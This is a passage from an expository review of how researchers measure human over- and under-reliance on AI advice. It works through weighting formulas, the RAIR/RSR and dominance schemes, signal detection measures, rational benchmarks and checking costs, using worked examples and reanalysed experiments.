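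The weight of 1.33 follows from the same formula, though it looks like a mistake. Suppose the person and the AI make very similar errors, but the person's are larger. If the person's estimate is higher than the AI's, both are probably too high, so the best guess is lower than both. Few people are likely to reason this way, but if some did, a researcher who changed every weight above 1 to 1 would hide it.

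Comparing participants' weights with the best weight can also reverse the apparent meaning of a result. In another experiment, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one person chosen at random from a pool of 314. They told the others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the algorithm more weight (0.34) than the single person (0.24). But the best weight is 0.5 for one equally skilled person's advice and close to 1 for the average of 314 people. Measured against these weights, participants under-relied on the algorithm more (by 0.66) than on the person (by 0.26).

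People can only aim for the best weight if they know how accurate they and the advisor are. Bednarik and Schultze analyse what happens when people misjudge this, assuming independent errors. Yaniv's average weight of 0.27, for instance, would be ideal for someone whose advisor's error variance (the square of the spread) was about 2.7 times their own. But the advisors in that study were slightly more accurate than the students, with an average error of 49.6 years against 56.1. The students may have overrated their own knowledge, or they may have known they were no better and still disliked giving up their own answers. The weight is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers would have to ask people how accurate they think each estimate is.

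The formula also explains why Bo and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people rely too much on GPT-4o's estimates in general. The researchers set the advice at five levels, from very low to very high, so that participants would see both good and bad advice. With this advice, participants' average error hardly changed, from 45.7% of the true number to 47.0%. That result depends on the mix of advice as well as on how participants used it. Finding the best weight for ordinary use would require the model's unselected estimates for many jars and people's unaided estimates for the same jars.

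## How is reliance on right advice separated from reliance on wrong advice?

On a yes-or-no question, the initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Researchers haven't agreed on what to call them or which ones count as reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe three schemes. The traditional scheme uses only the advice and the final answer. Schemmer and colleagues also use the initial answer, and count only cases where it differed from the advice. In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) study "dominance", the influence an AI system has on a person's judgement, and name all eight combinations.

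The table shows the labels and the counts for readers A and B. Each reader judged 100 cases and switched to the AI's answer in 24 of the 40 where they disagreed with it.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional scheme | RAIR and RSR scheme | Dominance scheme | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 50 | 50 |
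| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 | 22 |
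| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 10 | 10 |

The dominance labels are easy to misread because "over-reliance" covers any switch to the AI's answer. A reader who drops a wrong answer for the right one therefore shows "beneficial over-reliance". Under the other two schemes, the same switch is appropriate reliance.

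### Why one reader can over-rely 80% or 60% of the time

The traditional scheme gives two scores:

*over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations*

*under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations*

Neither score requires an initial answer, so researchers can use them when people see the advice from the start. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), the scores share a drawback with the agreement fraction, which is that people might have given the same answers without the advice.

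The AI is wrong on 20 of Reader A's cases, and A ends up with its answer on 16 of them, so A's over-reliance is 80%. But A had already made the same mistake on ten of those 16 before seeing any advice. On the other ten wrong recommendations, A started with the right answer and gave it up six times, or 60%. If A had never looked at the advice, the ten shared mistakes would still have given A an over-reliance score of 50%.

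If *s* is the share of the AI's mistakes that a person also makes unaided, and *g* is how often they give up a right answer for wrong advice, then on yes-or-no questions

*traditional over-reliance = s + (1 − s) × g*

as long as the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares. For A, that is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8. A more skilled reader who made only 20% of the AI's mistakes, but gave up right answers just as often as A, would score 68%. Experts can therefore look less over-reliant than novices when they are no better at resisting wrong advice.

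The 80% is still useful to a hospital deciding whether to rely on doctors to catch the AI's errors, because it is the share of those errors that remains after human review. The 60% is a better measure of how often the AI's advice leads A to abandon a right answer.

### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the shared mistakes and score the two kinds of disagreement separately:

*RAIR = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right*

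*RSR = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong*

Reader A has a RAIR of 18 ÷ 30 = 60% and an RSR of 4 ÷ 10 = 40%. Reader B has a RAIR of 22 ÷ 30 = 73% and an RSR of 8 ÷ 10 = 80%. A's over-reliance of 60% is 1 − RSR. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) had already proposed measuring appropriate reliance on two dimensions. Reporting both is useful because anyone can get a perfect RSR by ignoring the AI or a perfect RAIR by always following it.

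Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for dropping cases where the person and the AI agree at first. If the person keeps their answer, researchers can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person changes it, it is doubtful whether "reliance" describes what they did.

This is reasonable, but like the switch fraction, it leaves out 60 of the 100 cases in the example, including half of B's 20 final mistakes. The AI's agreement may have caused some of these mistakes, if B would otherwise have looked again and found the error. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) keeps such cases in its version of the dominance scheme and associates them with "automation complacency". The data don't establish complacency, since a reader who repeats a mistake may simply be sure of the answer. Showing whether the AI's agreement does harm would require a comparison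 with people who reconsider their answers without advice.

With more than two options, RAIR and RSR also omit some disagreements, because a switch from one wrong answer to another affects neither score.

The scores can also depend on very few cases. Campagner and colleagues object that rates of this kind use only part of the data and so tend to have wider confidence intervals. In the example, A's RSR comes from just ten cases, which gives it a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Even the 40-point difference between A's RSR and B's is only about twice its standard error. Scores for individual participants often depend on even fewer cases. In a study by He and colleagues, people answered logic questions in batches of six, with wrong advice on two of them, so a participant's RSR for a batch depended on two answers at most. A participant who was initially wrong on both had no RSR for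 that batch.

### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues' 2023 experiment with hotel reviews introduced many researchers to the two scores. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 199. Each participant judged 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for each correct decision. The AI was an older kind of text classifier, and half of its verdicts on the selected reviews were wrong. About half of the participants saw only the verdict. The rest also saw an explanation that highlighted in colour the words that had most influenced the AI.

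| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations reduced under-reliance without increasing over-reliance. The evidence for the reduction in under-reliance is borderline. They report a p-value of 0.05 for the rise in RAIR, but the test statistic (*t* = 1.95) suggests that the unrounded value was about 0.053, just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

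The second half is also uncertain. The fall in RSR was not significant (*p* = 0.54), but that doesn't show that RSR stayed the same. Judging by the standard errors, the data are compatible with a fall of around ten points, about as large as the rise in RAIR. Explanations might therefore have made people slightly more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong.

The best evidence that explanations helped is the change in accuracy after participants received advice. Accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points among participants who saw explanations and fell by 1.6 points among those who didn't, a significant difference (*p* = 0.02). But the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly, and neither group achieved complementary performance, Schemmer and colleagues' own test of appropriate reliance.

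### Better judgement or a greater willingness to switch?

A rise in RAIR can mean that people have become better at recognising right advice, or that they switch to the AI's answer more often whether it is right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Psychologists use it for tasks such as deciding whether a faint sound was present, where a listener can catch more sounds by hearing better or just by saying "yes" more often.

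In the case of advice, the theory assumes that each disagreement leaves a person with some impression of how convincing the AI's answer is. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The person switches whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression of right advice and that of wrong advice, and the threshold, written *c*, measures general reluctance to switch:

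*d′* = *z*(RAIR) − *z*(1 − RSR)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(RAIR) + *z*(1 − RSR)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the person switches equally often for right and wrong advice. A positive *c* means they tend to keep their own answer, and a negative *c* means they tend to switch.

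For B, *z*(0.73) is 0.62 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84, so *d′* is about 1.5. A switches in 60% of both kinds of disagreement, so A's *d′* is zero.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to reanalyse ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right, and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. The table compares these results with the hotel-review experiment and the two invented readers. The values of *d′* and *c* are calculated from average rates, so they only roughly describe how individuals behaved.

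| | Switched when advice was right | Switched when advice was wrong | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Reader B | 73% | 20% | 1.46 | 0.11 |
| Hotel reviews, verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Hotel reviews, with explanation | 38.9% | 30.6% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ten datasets combined | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw only the verdict switched almost as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right. Their high RSR of 72% therefore seems to reflect a general reluctance to switch, with almost no ability to tell good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, both sensitivity and willingness to switch appear slightly higher, but the experiment was too small to show how much each contributed.

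Poor judgment of advice and a poorly set threshold for accepting it call for different remedies. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%. People were bad at judging the advice but could have done much better just by accepting more of it. In another dataset, on the tone of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, and people's threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral. Switching to the AI's answer more or less often would have gained them little, so they needed to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

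Berger and colleagues also simulated a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right, but also in 53% of cases where it was wrong. This gives a *d′* of about 0.5, close to the 0.4 for people who received the advice themselves. On these figures, the second person differed from those people mainly by siding with the AI much more often, which improved overall accuracy because the AI was right in most disagreements.

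*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) uses the same theory to measure something different, so the two versions of *d′* are not comparable. Here *d′* measures how well people can tell two categories of images apart, such as real and fake. The study's 131 participants sorted images in one session without advice and another with supposed AI advice. Their *d′* was 0.95 without advice. With advice, it was 2.46 on images where the advice was right and 0.28 where it was wrong. If they had used the advice selectively, *d′* would have risen where the advice was right and stayed near 0.95 where it was wrong, so they were following wrong advice as well as right.

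Peters and Scharlau also told some participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants gained less from right advice than the others, and there was no clear sign that they were better protected from wrong advice. These separate scores suggest that the instruction did slight harm. The agreement rate alone would have suggested that it had no effect, because these participants accepted 76.8% of the recommendations and the others accepted 77.8%.

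### What single numbers conceal

A pair of scores makes it awkward to rank people or systems, so many researchers also report a single number. The obvious choice is final accuracy. Another is accuracy under initial disagreement, which He and colleagues define as

*right final answers after an initial disagreement ÷ all initial disagreements*

This measure leaves out the easy cases where everyone agrees, and it is still used alongside RAIR and RSR. For example, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports all three for an experiment where people made 50 predictions with advice from a panel of AIs. It treats the panel's majority recommendation as the advice.

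To see what these numbers can leave out, we can add a reader C, who starts with the same answers as A and B but always switches to the AI's answer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| RAIR | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| RSR | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Good switches minus bad, as a share of all switches | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

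B and C get the same score on both accuracy measures. B recognises most of the AI's mistakes but also rejects some good advice, while C accepts everything. If the AI got worse, B would catch many of the new mistakes and C would catch none.

The last row of the table shows what Campagner and colleagues call "dominance orientation". It runs from −1, when every change is for the worse, to +1, when every change is for the better. A scores 0.5 even though A switches without regard to whether the advice is right. The score is positive only because the AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so even random switching usually helps.

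The dominance scheme also includes two odds ratios, which compare a harmful combination with its beneficial counterpart. If *N* is the number of cases, the first is

*automation bias* = [*dropped* ÷ (*N* − *dropped*)] ÷ [*kept* ÷ (*N* − *kept*)]

where *dropped* is the number of right answers that a person gave up for wrong advice, and *kept* is the number that they kept despite wrong advice. Values above 1 mean that they dropped more than they kept. A's ratio is (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (4 ÷ 96) = 1.53, and B's is 0.23. The second ratio, "self-anchoring bias", does the same for wrong answers that a person kept or corrected after right advice. It is 0.62 for A and 0.31 for B.

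Campagner and colleagues prefer measures like these to rates such as RAIR and RSR. But when the cases in question are a small part of the total, the automation bias ratio is close to (1 − RSR) ÷ RSR, which is 1.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so it gives much the same information as RSR and depends on the same ten cases. It also cannot be calculated for C, who kept no right answers, because the formula would divide by zero.

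The ratios can still show patterns that agreement rates don't. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians. Clinicians and AI agreed on up to 81% of decisions, but the self-anchoring ratio in the study of MRI scans was 6.94. If the relevant cases were a small share of the total, then after right advice, clinicians in that study kept roughly seven wrong answers for every one they corrected.

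Sensitivity is also a single number, and it leaves out how willing a person is to switch, so someone with a high *d′* can still reject most good advice. It also has no finite value when a rate is 0% or 100%, as with C. One common fix, which Peters and Scharlau use, is to add half a case to every count. For C, this gives a *d′* of about 0.45, although C made no attempt to tell right advice from wrong. With few cases, a small positive *d′* may therefore result from the correction.

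### How the amount of reliance limits accuracy

All the measures that separate A from B need the person's answer from before they see the advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a researcher can learn without that answer. For yes-or-no decisions where the person sees the advice from the start, it uses three figures: how often the AI is right, how often the person follows it and how often the final decision is right.

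Suppose the AI is right on seven cases out of ten, and a person follows it on seven. If they follow the seven right recommendations, all ten decisions are right. If they follow one wrong recommendation, they must also have rejected a right one, so only eight decisions are right. If they follow two wrong recommendations, six are right, and if they follow all three, four are right. The same amount of reliance can lead to anything from 40% to 100% accuracy, depending on which recommendations the person follows.

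The amount of reliance also limits how accurate a person's decisions can be. Someone who follows this AI on only two cases must reject at least five right recommendations, so they can't get more than five decisions right. In general, if the AI is right on a share *q* of cases, a person can do better than the AI alone only by following more than a share 2*q* − 1 of its recommendations. This threshold rises with the AI's accuracy, from 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time to 80% for one that is right 90% of the time.

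Reporting only accuracy can therefore hide large differences in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half of a 70% accurate AI's recommendations at random, and so make the right decision 50% of the time. One kind of explanation makes them follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. Another makes them follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, although people in the second case follow three times as many recommendations, including all the wrong ones.

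Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, *Q*, for the quality of reliance to capture this difference. It is 0 if a person's accuracy is the lowest possible for the amount of advice they follow, and 1 if it is the highest possible. Readers A and B both end up agreeing with the AI on 84 of 100 cases, and the AI is right on 80, so their accuracy must be between 64% and 96%. A's 72% is a quarter of the way up that range, which gives a *Q* of 0.25, and B's 80% is halfway up, which gives 0.5.

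*Q* correctly ranks B above A, but its values are hard to compare between studies. Following half of a 70% accurate AI's recommendations at random gives an expected *Q* of 0.5, while following 84% of an 80% accurate AI's recommendations at random gives only 0.2. B's score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance, but the same score in another experiment could come from following advice at random. A's 0.25 is also slightly above chance, even though A's switches don't discriminate between right and wrong advice. A often knew the right answer before seeing the advice, and without initial answers *Q* can't separate that knowledge from good use of the AI.

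### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis counted the measures in their 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten experiments followed the traditional scheme, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' and two used the dominance scheme. Most reported several measures:

| Measure | Experiments that reported it |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
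| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 5 |

Results are hard to compare because use is split evenly between the traditional scheme and Schemmer and colleagues' scheme. A reader like A over-relies 80% of the time under one and 60% under the other. All three schemes also define appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* argues that such definitions lack a formal statistical basis.

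Thirteen experiments reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported the first without the second. Some of these may have used RAIR to measure how often people took right advice. Without such a measure, a change that made people ignore the AI altogether could look like a success.

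## How much reliance would a rational decision-maker show?

Most scores for over-reliance and under-reliance, including RAIR and RSR, depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which the person deciding whether to follow it doesn't yet know. Suppose an AI system recommends a biopsy for a patient with a 30% chance of cancer. The doctor agrees, because missing a cancer would be far worse than doing a needless biopsy. In seven out of ten such cases the biopsy will find nothing, and a researcher who scores the case by its outcome will count the doctor as having followed wrong advice, even though the decision was sound given what the doctor knew.

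This is the main objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman. They also point to a contradiction in published results. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems they should follow the AI more. Yet researchers who score the same decisions by outcome often attribute most of the lost performance to people accepting wrong advice.

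Reader A from the 100-case example shows how this can happen. A is right on 60 cases alone and 72 with the AI, and the AI alone is right on 80. Under the traditional scheme, A's over-reliance is 80% and under-reliance is 15%, which suggests that A should follow the AI less. But the AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, and A is equally likely to switch whether the AI is right or wrong. Unless A becomes better at choosing when to switch, each extra switch has a 75% chance of being correct.

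Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) had already proposed calling the case-by-case standard of appropriate reliance "outcome-graded" and the standard based on expected results "strategy-graded." Guo, Wu and colleagues contributed a way to calculate strategy-graded reliance.

### Too little reliance or poor discrimination?

Guo, Wu and colleagues treat each final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's initial answer and the AI's. They define the reliance level, γ, as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

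*γ* = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | initial answer ≠ AI's answer)

On yes-or-no questions, the reliance level is the switch fraction, which is 60% for both reader A and reader B. The remaining quantities are payoffs. In the example, each right answer earns one point.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | *R*<sub>∅</sub> | The better of two fixed policies: always keeping one's own answer or always following the AI |
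| Rational benchmark | *R* | The expected payoff from making the best choice in each case, given the available information |
| Value of complementation | Δ = *R* − *R*<sub>∅</sub> | How much that information could add |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | *R*<sup>m</sup>(*γ*) | The best expected payoff for someone held to reliance level *γ* |

The best reliance level is the one that the rational decision-maker reaches. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than that and under-rely if they follow it less often. The payoff they lose has two parts:

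*reliance loss* = (*R* − *R*<sup>m</sup>) ÷ Δ

*discrimination loss* = (*R*<sup>m</sup> − *actual score*) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

If the available information reveals who is right in every disagreement, a rational decision-maker follows the AI in 30 disagreements and rejects its advice in the other ten. This gives a benchmark of 90 and a best reliance level of 75%. The baseline is 80, the AI's own score, so Δ is 10. A and B each switch only 24 times. Even if every switch corrected a mistake, six correctable mistakes would remain, so the best possible score at their reliance level is 84.

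| | Reliance level | Best score at that level | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 60% | 84 | 72 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Reader B | 60% | 84 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reader C | 100% | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |

The two losses add up to 1 for anyone who only matches the baseline, as B and C do. A total below 1 means complementary performance. A and B both follow the AI slightly too rarely, but A loses three times as much as B from switching in the wrong cases.

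Reader C always switches and has no discrimination loss, despite making no attempt to tell good advice from bad. Someone who always ignored the AI would have none either. A small discrimination loss is therefore evidence of good judgement only if the person sometimes accepts advice and sometimes rejects it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues measure losses in payoff because a difference in reliance doesn't always lower the payoff. If the person and the AI are both guessing, for example, every level of reliance gives the same payoff.

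The benchmark also depends on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this the AI's marginal value and points out that an AI can become more accurate without adding much that an expert lacks. Suppose the AI in the example is replaced with one that is right on 85 cases, including all 60 that the reader gets right alone. The new AI is more accurate, but the benchmark falls from 90 to 85 because the reader is no longer right on any case that the AI gets wrong.

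### What if nobody could know who was right?

Now suppose the 100 cases contain no clue about who is right. The best policy is then to always follow the AI, as in the earlier example of the doctor and the scans. The benchmark drops to 80, the same as the baseline, so Δ is zero and neither loss can be calculated. A still scores eight points below the best policy, entirely because A follows the AI too rarely.

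Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Suppose 30 of the disagreements concern clear images and ten concern blurred ones, and the AI is right on 27 of the clear images and three of the blurred ones. Someone who knows only this should follow the AI on the clear images and reject its advice on the blurred ones, for a score of 50 + 27 + 7 = 84.

| What the information reveals | Benchmark | Best reliance level | A's losses (reliance, discrimination) | B's losses (reliance, discrimination) |
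|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is right in each case | 90 | 75% | 0.6, 1.2 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Only whether the image is blurred | 84 | 75% | 1.2, 1.8 | 1.2, −0.2 |
| Nothing | 80 | 100% | Undefined | Undefined |

A and B each behave the same way in all three rows, but their losses change. Some of the increase from the first row to the second comes from dividing by a smaller Δ, so losses from experiments with different Δs are hard to compare. B's negative loss means B did better than the blurring alone would allow at 60% reliance, either by luck or by noticing something else.

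Researchers seldom know how much a decision-maker could learn from the information in an experiment, so Guo, Wu and colleagues estimate the benchmark from above and below. For the upper bound, they treat every case in the data as unique and assume the rational decision-maker knows its answer. That decision-maker picks the right recommendation whenever either one is right, as in the first row of the table. This bound is too generous because it amounts to memorising the answers.

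For the lower bound, an algorithm sorts similar cases into groups, and the decision-maker must use a single policy within each group, as with the clear and blurred images. Too few groups hide useful differences, while too many bring back the memorising. The researchers therefore work out the policies on one part of the data, test them on another, and choose a number of groups for which the two results stay close. The true benchmark should lie between the two bounds, but the range can be wide. In the example, it would run from 84 to 90, and Δ from 4 to 10.

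The lower bound can also leave out information that only the person has. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a clinician who can observe things about a patient that the AI's data don't contain. A benchmark calculated without those observations may be too low, and the clinician may beat it by using them.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. They used the upper bound for their main results and reached the same conclusions with the lower bound.

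Lai and Tan's participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, accepted more of the AI's verdicts and were more accurate when the AI gave them more information. In the reanalysis, the AI alone did better than people with the AI in every condition, and even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little from people's own answers. The experiment could therefore show whether people followed the AI too little, but gave them almost no chance to outperform it.

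People who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, although the two groups' reliance losses were similar. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people judge when the AI was likely to do better than they would. This is surprising because the figure was the same for every review. People who saw it also accepted the most advice, and as reader C shows, accepting more advice can reduce discrimination loss even when people's judgement is no better.

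The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used an AI about as accurate as its users. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with the AI's help, and some also saw explanations of its answers. They did better than people or the AI alone, but the explanations didn't help overall. Explanations improved results when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance.

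In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than was best, but this lowered their scores only slightly. A rational decision-maker with the same reliance level would have scored almost as well as one who was free to choose any level. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have recovered little of it. People needed help to tell which answers to doubt. Discrimination loss was still the larger of the two losses when the decision-maker could use only groups of similar questions. This makes the finding more convincing than the upper bound alone would, because almost anyone discriminates badly compared with someone who has memorised the answers.

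In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Accuracy didn't clearly differ between people who saw the AI's prediction straight away and those who gave their own answer first. In the reanalysis, the answer-first group had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought overall reliance closer to the best level without helping people decide which predictions to follow. The opposite changes in the two losses could explain why overall accuracy hardly differed.

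### Initial answers and payoffs

The framework requires the answer a person would have given alone, but in the re-arrest experiment, people who saw the AI's prediction straight away never gave an unaided answer. The framework therefore treats the human recommendation as a draw from the answers people tend to give to the same case. As in other advice-first experiments, the result can describe people only on average.

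The framework also limits the rational decision-maker to choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. This excludes averaging the two estimates, which is often the best way to use numerical advice, and giving a third answer that occurs to someone only after seeing the other two.

A bigger difficulty is that researchers have to know what each outcome is worth. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's simple rule for biopsies, a biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a needless one is worth 0, and not doing one is worth a fixed amount ε between 0 and 1. The doctor should do a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is greater than ε. The patient with a 30% chance of cancer should have the biopsy if ε is 0.2 but not if it is 0.5. A doctor following the same advice could therefore be relying on it appropriately or too much, depending on ε.

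In laboratory tasks, researchers can set the payoff themselves. The re-arrest experiment scored predictions with a formula that rewards accuracy. A judge's decision is more complicated. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes judges weighing a defendant's freedom against public safety as they choose among release, release with conditions, bail and detention. The reliance level that produces the most accurate predictions isn't necessarily best for that decision, and people disagree about how to weigh the two concerns.

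### The cost of checking

The rational benchmark also ignores the effort of thinking. In the 100-case example, always following the AI gives 80 right answers with almost no effort. Reaching 90 means studying all 40 disagreements closely enough to see who is right, so each extra right answer takes four close examinations. If a right answer isn't worth that much effort, the sensible policy is to follow the AI every time. An ordinary user would also have to answer all 100 cases to find the disagreements. In an answer-first experiment, people have to do that work before they see the advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen to do it.

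Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for when it is rational to accept an answer without solving the problem. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub> and *P*<sub>H</sub> be the AI's and the person's chances of being right, *k* the cost of solving the problem and *s* the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer. Solving it changes the expected payoff by (*P*<sub>H</sub> − *P*<sub>AI</sub>) × *s* − *k*, so a rational person accepts the AI's answer if

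*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *k* ÷ *s*

Suppose a person would be right 90% of the time and the AI 85%. If a right answer is worth £10 more than a wrong one, the person gains 50p on average by solving the problem themselves instead of taking the AI's answer. If they would pay £1 to avoid the effort, they should accept the AI's answer. If a right answer is worth £1,000 more, the average gain is £50 and they should solve the problem themselves.

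Holstein and colleagues call the first choice over-reliance because the person would have been more accurate alone. That is right if only accuracy counts, but if the payoff also includes effort, the person has chosen the better policy.

People can also check an answer without solving the whole problem. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) accordingly treats solving alone, checking the AI's answer and using it unchecked as three separate actions. If a successful check lets the person correct the mistake, and checking never spoils a right answer, then checking is worthwhile when

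*AI's error rate × share of errors the check catches × s > cost of the check*

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a check catches half of its errors, the check is worth 50p on average when £10 is at stake. By this reasoning, people should check more when mistakes are expensive and when checking is easy.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested both predictions in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%, about the same as people's in pilot tests. Over-reliance meant accepting a wrong suggestion.

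Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on hard ones, where tracing a marked route saves much more work than it does on a small maze. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") was less effective than highlighting it and no better than giving no explanation. For a group of 15 people, the highlighting turned blue wherever the AI's route went through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion.

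The fourth experiment varied the reward. Each of 114 participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. If the AI is wrong one time in five, even a perfect check adds an average of only 0.2 cents per maze at the lower reward, compared with ten cents at the higher one. Skipping a check that would earn 0.2 cents seems reasonable when the maze is 50 by 50 squares, but the over-reliance score counts every resulting error against the participant.

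In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their reward to see the AI's route as well as its suggestion. They gave up about 17 more credits, out of a possible 100, for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones. They also gave up about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written description. Participants were therefore willing to give up more for explanations that saved them more effort.

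The maze experiments are good evidence that people respond to effort and reward, but mazes are unusually easy to check. The AI's wrong routes always crossed a wall, so anyone who traced the route could be certain of the mistake. Few medical or legal explanations offer this kind of proof. Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results on explanations and judge that only five involved explanations that let people verify the answer. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five, but in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so the pattern needs testing on new tasks.

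### Do rewards make people think for themselves?

Holstein and colleagues tried paying people to solve problems themselves. They gave 180 participants five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each right answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image independently. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving an image on which the AI had low confidence.

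| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted answers outright, but overall accuracy barely changed. Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point gain from the targeted bonus was statistically significant (*t* = 5.04). But the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally give a *t* of about 0.5 with 60 people in each group. Their weighting of the data seems to have made the result look much more certain than it was.

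Written comments confirm that some participants also chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Measuring only how often people clicked "accept" would have counted these answers as independent. Measuring how often people's answers matched the AI's could lead to the opposite mistake, because a person who solves an image correctly without copying will still match the AI whenever it is right.

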